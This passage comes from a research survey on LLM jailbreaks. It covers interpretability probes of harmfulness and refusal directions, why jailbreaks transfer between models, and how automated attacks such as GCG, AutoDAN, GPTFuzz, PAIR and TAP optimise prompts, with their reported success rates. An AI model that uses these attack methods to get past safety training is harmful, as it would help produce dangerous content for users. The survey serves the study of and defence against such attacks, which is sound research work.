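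Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change activations, and these results look less specific to each attack. They tested 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak, which the five models answered 21.0% of the time on average. Pushing activations towards what a neural-network probe associated with jailbreak success raised this rate to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. Linear probes had smaller effects, changing the rate to 27.8% and 15.2% respectively. It is hard to see why probes that had learned only the quirks of particular attacks would affect requests that contain no attack.

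The paper is careful about its claim. It allows that universal features may exist and that these probes were simply unable to find them.

### How both results could be right

The two studies used different models. Ball and colleagues mostly studied models on which many jailbreaks worked, whereas the median method in Kirch and colleagues' study succeeded only 2–26% of the time. Ministral, the only model on which probes carried over fairly well to new attacks, was also the easiest to jailbreak and had no explicit safety training. Jailbreaks may look more alike on weakly defended models, although Ball and colleagues' smaller tests on Llama are some evidence against this.

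Jailbreak vectors and probes rely on different comparisons. A jailbreak vector is the average difference in activations between jailbroken and plain requests, so it includes all the effects of the rewording, even those that have no bearing on success. A probe has to separate the jailbreaks that succeed from those that fail. Two jailbreak methods can produce similar average shifts even if different details decide whether a particular prompt works.

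Ball and colleagues left out the Base64 and ROT13 jailbreaks, the clearest cases of mismatched generalisation in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Most of the remaining attacks were in readable language, which makes them more likely to share a mechanism.

The most important difference is between steering a model and predicting what it will do. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the model back towards its state for a plain harmful request, which it refuses. This could restore the refusal however the jailbreak had prevented it. The steering results are good evidence that jailbreaks have a common effect inside the model before it answers, but much weaker evidence that they produce that effect in the same way.

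Kumar and Ahuja argue for explaining each successful jailbreak separately. Their method, LOCA, starts from a jailbroken prompt and the plain request that the model refused. It replaces interpretable features of the jailbroken prompt's activations, one at a time, with their values from the plain request. At each step, it chooses the change that it estimates will bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal. On a Llama model, about six changes restored the refusal on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. This shows that a short, specific explanation is often possible, but not that explanations differ fundamentally between jailbreaks, because different changes could all feed into the same refusal signal.

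A better test would use the same models, requests and jailbreaks for both steering and prediction. For each type of jailbreak, researchers would compare prompts that succeeded with prompts of the same type that failed, so that a vector or probe couldn't do well just by recognising the type. They would then test whether the vector or probe predicted success for other types and restored refusals against them. They would also need to apply each vector to harmless requests with the same jailbreak wording. If the model refused those too, the vector would be making it refuse more in general rather than reversing what the jailbreak had changed.

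If different jailbreaks share a mechanism from the early layers onward, vectors from those layers should transfer across jailbreak types in both tests. If their mechanisms converge only in later layers, prediction across types should fail in early layers and improve near the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and Ball and colleagues' harmfulness vector are both ambiguous. The model refused most of the harmful requests used to compute them and answered most of the harmless ones, so a vector that separates the two groups could represent harm, refusal or a mixture.

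Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. They recorded activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it in a chat model's input.

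At the last token of the request, the model's activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last formatting token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues built from these two positions had a similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

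Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The normal answer for a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" in a room is "No", which also sounds like a refusal. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the model began answering "Certainly", as if the request had become dangerous. When they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No". The refusal direction apparently makes the model more likely to refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

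This result also complicates the evidence for harmfulness suppression. Zhao and colleagues point out that many earlier studies, including a 2024 version of Ball and colleagues' paper, measured at the end of the input, where refusal dominates. A jailbreak prompt might resemble a harmless request there only because the model is about to answer both. Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis, averaging over the whole request, and still found a drop in harmfulness, but it was smaller on every model except MPT.

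The choice of layer may also matter. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar structure in five model families. Ball and colleagues took their vectors from middle layers, where the two signals may be harder to separate.

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) traced the two signals through each layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP, which then processes each token separately. They compared 18 pretrained models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their chat versions. Linear probes were better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests when applied to the attention parts than to the MLPs, especially in early layers. Chat training didn't consistently improve the probes' performance, so the pretrained models already had the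 information.

They measured refusal by calculating how much each part of the model raised the likelihood of typical refusal words relative to typical compliance words. Chat training strengthened the MLPs' contribution for harmful requests in all 18 pairs, and the median share of that contribution coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In six reasoning models, this signal stayed weak while the model reasoned and became strong only where the answer began. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. It also suggests that developers mainly teach a model to act on a distinction it had already learned.

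### Misjudging a request or answering it anyway

In many jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues took successful jailbreaks and checked whether the activation at the end of the request was closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. The table gives the percentage that were closer to the harmful average.

| Model | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates | Optimised suffixes |
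| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0 | 53.5 | 100.0 |

The templates are ready-made prompts into which the attacker inserts a request. On the two Llama models, requests in every successful template still registered as harmful, but the models answered them anyway. The measure correctly placed 78.5–100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it doesn't simply label everything harmful. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the dividing line between the two averages is somewhat arbitrary. A request that still counts as harmful may also register less strongly than it did without the template.

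Persuasion more often changed the model's assessment of harmfulness itself. On Llama 2, more than half of the successful persuasive prompts registered as harmless. Some of these readings could be accurate, because the prompts came from Zeng and colleagues' method, which sometimes turns a request for instructions into one for a general description.

Weng and colleagues found a similar mixture on three models. ReNeLLM, which wraps requests in nested scenarios, had the weakest harm signal and the highest success rate. PAIR left more of the harm signal in place, but the model produced little refusal signal in response. These are averages for each attack, so they don't show what happened with any one prompt.

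Kumar and Ahuja cite an earlier estimate by Zou and colleagues that the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues note that the study covered only two types of jailbreak on one model, Vicuna. The table above suggests that no single percentage will hold for all jailbreaks and models.

A model can also represent harm without using that information, so a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's decision. Zhao and colleagues' reversed question is useful here because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer. This shows that the model can use the signal when asked about harm directly, but not that it uses the signal in the same way during a jailbreak.

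### What this means for competing objectives

If jailbreaks work through competing objectives, the model should still represent the request as harmful, but another tendency, such as following instructions, should outweigh its tendency to refuse. The template results on Llama fit this explanation well. Persuasive prompts that the model represents as harmless fit it less well, because the model is less inclined to refuse them in the first place. These prompts are closer to pure semantic inducement.

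However, a strong harm signal followed by compliance doesn't prove that objectives competed. Ball and colleagues point out that mismatched generalisation could also produce a strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal. A model might recognise harm in an unfamiliar kind of prompt but never have learned to refuse prompts of that kind.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to measure both refusal and the tendency that overrides it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) begins to do this by strengthening or weakening individual attention heads, which are small components of the attention part, and by using a reversed question like Zhao and colleagues'. This helps separate the heads that register harm from those that carry out a refusal or control how the text continues.

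Wei and colleagues' two versions of prefix injection would make a good test of whether competing objectives explain the difference in success. One asks the model to begin with a cheerful agreement and the other with "Hello!", but the request is the same and the prompts are about equally unusual. If competing objectives are the explanation, the harm signal should be equally strong for both, and the refusal signal should recover after the model writes the greeting but stay weak after it writes the cheerful agreement.

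## Why one jailbreak works on several models

A jailbreak written for one model often works on others its author never tried. This matters for security because an attacker can develop a prompt on a downloadable model, where no company monitors its use, and then use it on a commercial one. Ball and colleagues found signs that different jailbreaks affect the same model in similar ways. Transfer raises the converse question of why the same jailbreak affects different models.

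### Requests, versions and developers

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three things that don't always occur together. A jailbreak transfers across requests if the same wording works when the attacker inserts a different question, and many papers call such a jailbreak universal. The best prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection came close, working on every illegal-activity question put to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

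A jailbreak transfers across versions if it still works after a model is updated. Most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 stopped working after its November 2023 update. A jailbreak transfers across developers if it works on another company's model. AIM worked on most of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 but failed on Claude, so a jailbreak can transfer across requests without transferring across developers.

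A jailbreak method can also work on several models when no single prompt does. Russinovich and colleagues jailbroke seven models with Crescendo, adapting each conversation to the model's replies. Their result shows that vulnerability to gradual escalation is common, but it does not show whether a fixed prompt would work on a new model.

Studies also define transfer differently. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, count a prompt as transferring if it produces harmful answers on both the original model and the new one. Angell and colleagues ask how well a prompt's success on a source model predicts its success on a target model. Suppose that 20% of prompts work on the source, 50% on the target and 10% on both. Half of the prompts that work on the source also work on the target, but so do half of all the prompts, so success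 on the source doesn't help an attacker predict success on the target.

### What different models have in common

Models from different companies learn from largely the same public text. If prefix injection works because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic agreement in that text, it should have some effect on any model trained on that text.

Developers also train their models for similar objectives. They reward both helpful answers and refusals, so a prompt that sets the two against each other could work on many models. This explains why the same families of jailbreak keep reappearing, but not why a particular prompt works on GPT-4 and fails on Claude, since both are trained for these conflicting objectives.

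Different models may learn to refuse from examples with the same gaps, such as too few requests in the past tense. Some models also learn to refuse from another model's responses. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it could have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its style.

Finally, models may represent text in similar ways. If two models represent a disguised harmful request much like a harmless one, the same disguise could work on both. This explanation overlaps with the others because training data and objectives shape a model's representations, which in turn affect how far refusal training generalizes to requests it did not include.

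*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds a more basic condition, that the attack must use an input both models can receive. The paper proves, for a simple case, that two networks can produce the same outputs from the same inputs while representing those inputs differently. It then compares attacks on the input with attacks built in one model's internal representations. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they targeted but did not transfer to others.

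A 2026 version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, uses the same idea to explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models that accept images. Each model uses its own component to convert images into activations, whereas text enters in a form that models share. This helps explain why text jailbreaks can transfer, but not why only some of them do.

### Measuring how alike two models are

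Angell and colleagues tested whether similar representations predict transfer between models. To measure similarity, they checked whether prompts with similar activations in one model also had similar activations in the other. They couldn't compare the activations directly because these are lists of numbers that differ in length between models, and the same position need not mean the same thing in each.

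They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt, they found the *k* other prompts with the closest activations and drew a link to each, with *k* set to 100. If $G_f$ is the set of links for model *f*, the mutual nearest-neighbour similarity of models *f* and *f′* is

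$$m(f,f')=\frac{|G_f\cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f\cup G_{f'}|}$$

The top is the number of links that both models have, and the bottom is the number that at least one has. For example, with *k* = 1 and four prompts asking for a cake recipe, a bread recipe, a poem about rain and a poem about snow, one model might link each recipe to the other recipe and each poem to the other poem. A second model might do the same, except that it links the snow poem to the cake recipe. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 0.6.

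With *k* at 100, a similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours on average. If the neighbours were chosen at random, the models would share about one.

Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the measure would not depend on refusals. But they chose the layer that best predicted transfer, so the correlation might have been somewhat weaker with a layer fixed in advance.

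### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, for a total of over two million responses. Repeated sampling was useful because the ten responses to nearly one in five prompts included both the lowest and the highest possible score.

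The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, the researchers used a prompt's mean score on the source to predict whether it would work on the target, meaning that its best score there would reach 0.5. They evaluated the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had a higher source score than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

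Suppose two prompts worked on the target and had source scores of 0.8 and 0.3, while three failed and had source scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The success has the higher source score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions for each pair of models and found that it tended to rise with similarity. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Less similar pairs varied, and strong jailbreaks also transferred well between some of them. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

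The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But just six models were that large, and they form only 15 pairs. Three of the six are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and two are Qwen 2.5 models. Angell noted that models in the same family are more similar, perhaps because they share training data. They probably share refusal data too, so part of the trend could reflect who made the models rather than their size.

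The AUROC also doesn't depend on how many prompts work. If only one prompt in a thousand worked on the target, and those were the strongest prompts on the source, the AUROC would be 1. A high value means an attacker can tell which prompts are most likely to transfer, even if very few do.

### Making one model resemble another

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues made some models more alike through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). They used three pairs from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to harmless instructions only. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone can weaken refusals. According to Angell, leaving out these refusals broke the student's safety training completely.

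Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. The pair with the largest change went from 0.28 to 0.42, which is equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. Transfer from student to teacher also rose, both for the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and for new attacks optimised against the student.

For the fixed set, the researchers took the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their scores on the teacher. This average rose because a different group of prompts now counted as strong on the student. The teacher never changed, so each prompt worked on it as well as before.

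Angell reported that the AIM jailbreak at first scored almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted it. After Qwen, the student, learned from the harmless answers of Llama, the teacher, it resisted AIM much better. Suppose half of the prompts that worked well on Qwen were AIM prompts scoring 0 on Llama, and the other half scored 0.6 there, for an average of 0.3. If the AIM prompts stopped working on Qwen, the remaining strong prompts would average 0.6 on Llama. No prompt would have become more effective, but success on Qwen would be a better guide to success on Llama.

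The new attacks are better evidence that similarity itself helps an attacker, because they differed before and after distillation. Their transfer rate rose slightly for the smallest models and more for the larger ones. Further training of any kind might change how well the student's attacks transfer, so training it on an unrelated model's answers would be a useful control.

### Flawed representations or similar gaps

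Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because refusal training fails to generalise. Their results support a weaker claim, that models which represent text similarly tend to fail on the same prompts. Mismatched generalisation could also produce this pattern. If two models have similar representations and learned to refuse from similarly narrow examples, they should fail to refuse much the same new prompts. The similarity measure doesn't identify a particular flaw, and Angell said in the talk that the underlying mechanism was still unknown.

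A listener at the talk objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet only the trained version would refuse harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the listener's example still shows that similar representations of harmless prompts can't guarantee similar refusals.

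*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the 2026 version of the paper, adds that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. Some of the 20 models were very small and may have been unable to decode the ciphers, which could explain part of the difference. In the talk, Angell showed an example in which a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave a harmless answer.

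Not all personas transfer well. Angell reports that AIM worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models. His persona category also includes PAIR and Zeng and colleagues' persuasive rewrites, so the result applies to a broad group of readable prompts, not only role-play.

The study's scope also limits the conclusion. All 20 models come from three families and have open weights. The distillation test covered three student-teacher pairs, each trained once with the same settings. It is uncertain whether the measure would predict transfer to a commercial model, whose activations outsiders can't record.

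### Optimised strings that fail on other models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found little reliable transfer of triggers, the strings that GCG and similar attacks add to a request, across 13 open models. They measured a trigger's effect as the success rate with the trigger minus the rate for the plain requests, counting negative differences as zero.

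Zou and colleagues, who created GCG, reported that triggers made on Vicuna and Guanaco models also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and others. Meade and colleagues made new triggers on the same groups of models. These triggers had some effect on a few other models, including MPT and Koala, but almost none on the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models.

They also repeated part of the original experiment with its original scoring method. The results were similar for the four models that both studies tested, but the attacks did not transfer to Llama 2, for which Zou and colleagues had reported no figures. The original claim was apparently too broad because it was based on too few well-defended open models.

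Triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. This seems to contradict the idea that similar models share weaknesses, but Angell and colleagues' account also requires a jailbreak to work well on the source model. Triggers made for the 13-billion-parameter model raised the jailbreak success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little success to transfer.

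The six resistant models were all trained for safety partly through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. Models fine-tuned only to imitate examples were much more vulnerable. Triggers optimised for 100 steps raised success rates by at least 40 points on five of these fine-tuned models, but had no effect on Llama 2 7B or one of the Starling models. Most of the fine-tuned models were good at refusing plain harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the weakness.

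However, preference optimisation may not be why some models resist triggers. In the study's one controlled comparison, the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data in two ways, by imitation and by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Triggers jailbroke both versions about equally easily. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or its training data may have been too small for DPO to work well. Several of the resistant models had also undergone extensive human red teaming, so better refusal data could explain their resistance just as well as the training method does.

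The experiment is more informative about pretraining. Llama 2's chat model and the fine-tuned model Saferpaca started from the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter model. Triggers from other models transferred well to Saferpaca but hardly at all to the chat model. Evidently, models can start from the same pretrained model without sharing a weakness, and safety training can make a large difference. This is close to the listener's example, although Meade and colleagues didn't measure how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts.

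Another fine-tuned model was trained on the Llama 2 chat model's answers. It refused plain requests almost as reliably as Llama 2 chat but did not acquire its resistance to optimised triggers. Qwen, however, acquired some of Llama 3.1's resistance to AIM. Training on another model's answers may transfer resistance to some readable prompts more easily than resistance to optimised triggers, but two cases with different models and data are too few to establish this.

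The triggers transferred much better across requests than across models. Meade and colleagues optimised each trigger on 25 requests and then tested it on new ones. On four fine-tuned models, the triggers worked even better on 25 unseen requests from the same collection. They also worked well on requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics, although they had not been optimised for either.

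Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer a possible reason. Transfer correlated strongly with three properties: how much the plain request activates the model's refusal direction, how strongly the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and how much it otherwise changes the activations. Similarity in meaning between requests correlated only weakly with transfer, so a suffix that counteracts the refusal signal could work on requests about quite different subjects.

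### Do fluent prompts transfer better?

Hand-written prompts such as DAN have worked on models from several companies, while many GCG strings have failed on models other than those they were optimized against. A fair comparison has to test both kinds of prompt with the same requests and judge.

Meade and colleagues tested how well jailbreaks from GCG, BEAST and AutoDAN transfer between models, using the safety classifier Llama Guard to judge all three. BEAST builds a string from tokens to which the source model assigns high probability, and AutoDAN repeatedly rewrites fluent jailbreaks. All three transferred inconsistently from Vicuna models and did particularly badly on the preference-trained models, so fluency alone is not enough to make a jailbreak transfer.

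AutoDAN's prompts are still optimised, and optimisation may favour details that matter only to the source model. Prompts written by people have this problem less. Comparing AutoDAN with GCG can't test this advantage of handwritten prompts, because both methods use optimisation. Angell and colleagues' comparison of personas with ciphers can't test it either, because people designed most of the ciphers too.

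Selection may also make hand-written prompts seem to transfer between models better than they do. People share the prompts that work, and those that work on several models spread furthest. Researchers who collect popular prompts therefore start with ones that have already passed many informal tests, whereas they usually test an optimised string soon after making it. A fairer test would compare newly written prompts with newly optimised strings that work equally well on one source model, using the same judge to score both on the same target models.

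### Between small and large models

Transfer is useful to an attacker when a jailbreak made on a small open model also works on a large commercial one. Cai and colleagues cite the original GCG results, in which strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They point out that companies may have since patched their models or added filters that outsiders can't see. By February 2026, Angell thought such strings no longer worked well on most models.

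Angell and colleagues always made the student smaller than the teacher to imitate an attack on a closed frontier model. Their largest teacher was an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, so the experiment shows how such an attack might work, but they did not test it on a frontier model.

Galisai and colleagues' 2026 benchmark gives more direct evidence about commercial models, though not about prompts developed on small models. Fluent prompts prepared in advance worked on models from different developers, but far more often on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

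Cai and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, from large models to small ones. They used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to make jailbreaks for three models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and tried them on six models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Transfer rates varied widely, and sampling up to 35 responses per prompt instead of one hardly raised them. Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to produce unsafe text, whereas GCG prompts often led to at least a few unsafe responses out of 20.

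Some of these responses may not reflect transfer. OPT-125M, one of the small models, is pretrained and has no refusal training, so it might continue a harmful request in a harmful way without any jailbreak. Comparing the jailbreaks with plain harmful requests, instead of harmless ones, would show whether the added wording mattered. In one example from the paper, OPT-125M responded to a request about automating hate speech with speculation about how often the bot would try to kill it. Llama Guard can flag a reply like that as unsafe even though the reply doesn't answer the request.

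## Comparison with automated optimisation attacks

An optimisation attack replaces a person's guesswork with a program that repeatedly changes a prompt, measures how close each new version comes to success and keeps the better ones. The main methods differ in the text they start from, how they change it and how they score it. They also borrow a lot from hand-designed jailbreaks. The best-known method aims for the same kind of opening to the model's reply as prefix injection, and several others start from prompts that people wrote.

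### Searching for an agreeable opening

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which leaves the request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called the suffix, to the end. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase, called the target, which agrees to help and repeats the request. For a model that will not reveal how a certain novel ends, the target might be "Certainly, here is how the novel ends".

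If *q* is the request, *s* the suffix and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ the tokens of the target, GCG tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid q,s,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model begins its response with the whole target. It is about 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand, about 0.7 for one in two, and zero if the model is certain to begin that way.

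A suffix consists of separate tokens, so a program can't adjust it smoothly, and testing every possible replacement would take far too long. GCG therefore uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss, tests a random sample of the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats the process. In one published comparison, GCG ran for 500 rounds with 512 candidates in each, or 256,000 evaluations for a single request. To find one suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests and models.

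Zou and colleagues, who developed GCG, took the idea of making a model begin its response agreeably from earlier work, including Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks, but noted that instructing a model to do so was only marginally successful. Prefix injection depends on the model obeying that instruction, and later models mostly don't. GCG instead searches for text that makes the agreeable opening likely, even if the text is meaningless. Once the model has produced the opening, both attacks rely on it continuing in the same way.

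The target response repeats the request because a model that begins with only "Sure" may go on to do something other than answer it. A suffix with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Wei and colleagues' "Hello!" prompt failed for a similar reason.

Zou and colleagues (2023) reported that GCG produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna, with transfer rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested GCG more strictly in *AdvPrefix*. They ran it with its usual target on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, labelled 800 responses by hand, and counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. The attack failed about 90% of the time on all four models.

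Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but would begin with the agreeable phrase and then stop or write something useless. In one published example, a model gave gardening advice in response to a request about planting a bomb. Suffixes with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more incomplete or useless answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. It also stayed high when Zhu and colleagues wrote the target into the reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero.

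So for these models, getting the agreeable opening was no longer enough. But the search could still work with different target openings. When Zhu and colleagues chose openings for each model that were natural for it and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70% (the paper's abstract gives 14% and 80%). The models had apparently learned to handle one familiar opening but not others, which is the kind of gap that mismatched generalisation predicts.

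### Programs that start from human templates

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCG's loss but searches with a genetic algorithm, which evolves a population of prompts. It starts with a handwritten DAN-type prompt and has a language model rephrase it to create variety. In each round, the algorithm keeps the prompts with the lowest loss unchanged and alters others by exchanging sentences between them, swapping words or having the language model rewrite them. The resulting prompts are still readable English.

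The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's 520 requests that each method got answered, according to a language model that checked the responses.

| Method | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten DAN prompt | 34 | 35 | 3 |
| GCG | 88 | 98 | 43 |
| AutoDAN | 92 | 94 | 66 |

To measure how much the handwritten DAN prompt contributed, Liu and colleagues also ran a simple version of the search from an ordinary prompt of similar length, which told the model to act as an assistant that answers everything. The success rate on Llama 2 was 28%, compared with 42% when the search started from DAN. Better ways of changing the prompts raised the rate to 66%. Starting from DAN therefore helped, even though the prompt hardly ever worked on Llama 2 as written, but improving the search helped more.

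*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a program looks for bugs by feeding another program many slightly altered inputs. Its method, GPTFuzz, starts with 77 jailbreak templates from the internet, each with a slot for a question. It picks a template and has a language model write another in the same style, merge it with a second template, or lengthen, shorten or rephrase it. It then puts a question in the slot and sends the prompt to the target model. If a classifier judges the answer to be a jailbreak, the new template joins the collection.

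This score shows only whether an attempt succeeded, so it provides much less guidance than GCG's loss. However, GPTFuzz needs no access to the model's internals. It partly makes up for the missing guidance by favouring templates that have done well while still returning to neglected ones.

Before changing any templates, Yu and colleagues tested all 77 on 100 questions. The best one worked on 99% of the questions with both Vicuna and the ChatGPT of mid-2023. On Llama 2, the best worked on 20%, 47 templates never worked, and no template worked on 46 of the questions. They report success rates above 90% on both ChatGPT and Llama 2 after mutating the templates, even when the search began with templates that had failed.

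AutoDAN and GPTFuzz start from jailbreaks written by people. A person supplies the basic idea, such as a character without rules, and the program finds a version that a particular model hasn't been trained to refuse. The new prompts tend to resemble the old ones, however, so a filter that detects the original templates can often detect the new prompts too.

### Models that rewrite the prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search algorithm with a second language model. In its method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker sees the prompt, the answer and the verdict, explains what it would improve and tries again. The target sees each prompt in a fresh conversation.

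PAIR needs no starting template, but it relies on human ideas about what works. Its three sets of instructions direct the attacker to use role-play, logical appeals or endorsements by authorities, in line with Zeng and colleagues' work on persuasion. Role-play was the most effective and produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks PAIR found on Vicuna.

In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), variety seems to matter more than refinement. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and each further attempt added less. Chao and colleagues therefore ran 30 short conversations for every request, with up to three attempts in each. A person who tried 30 different ideas and lightly revised each one would be doing much the same.

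*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt. An evaluator model removes the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and only the best-scoring prompts go on to the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded for 60% with 37.7.

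The researchers then removed each addition in turn. Writing only one version per round reduced success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing the evaluator's pruning kept success within 12 percentage points of the original 84% but nearly doubled the number of queries. The attack's success therefore depends more on writing several versions than on pruning, which mainly reduces the number of queries.

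Later methods combine the two kinds of search. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had an attacker model write fluent prompts and scored them with GCG's loss, which is based on the probability of an agreeable opening. Another model compared the prompts and described why some scored better. The attack produces readable prompts like a hand-designed jailbreak, optimises a numerical target like GCG and uses written critiques like PAIR, so it doesn't clearly belong to any of the usual categories.

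### What happens when everyone takes the same test

Researchers who invent an attack usually choose the tests that compare it with others. Chu and colleagues, who had no attack of their own to promote, ran 17 attacks on the same 160 questions with the same judge. GCG and AutoDAN need a model's weights, so the team could run them only on the five open models. The table therefore averages the results separately for the open models (Vicuna, ChatGLM3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and the closed ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2). The last column shows results for Llama 3.1, the newest of these models, which all date from 2023 and 2024.

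| Method | Five open models (%) | Three closed models (%) | Llama 3.1 alone (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 40 | 43 | 39 |
| AIM (handwritten) | 41 | 83 | 0 |
| GCG | 57 | – | 48 |
| AutoDAN | 70 | – | 50 |
| GPTFuzz | 53 | 58 | 25 |
| PAIR | 53 | 73 | 41 |
| TAP | 57 | 75 | 43 |
| LAA | 85 | 86 | 55 |

LAA, the most successful method, combines a hand-designed template with a random search for a suffix. This is further evidence that human design and automated search work well together.

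AIM did better on the closed models than PAIR, TAP or GPTFuzz, even though it is a fixed text that got one attempt per question and the automated methods could revise their prompts up to 50 times. It never worked on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. Its success rate on the open models averaged 41%, but it was at least 93% on two of them and at most 13% on the other three.

The plain questions succeeded 39% of the time with Llama 3.1 and the jailbreak never did, so the jailbreak must have made the model refuse questions that it would otherwise have answered. The shared templates had the same effect on GPT-3.5 after its November 2023 update. This effect also distorts the averages for the other methods. Across all models and attacks, jailbreaks lowered the success rate for adult content from 83% to 61% but raised it for disinformation from 8% to 47%.

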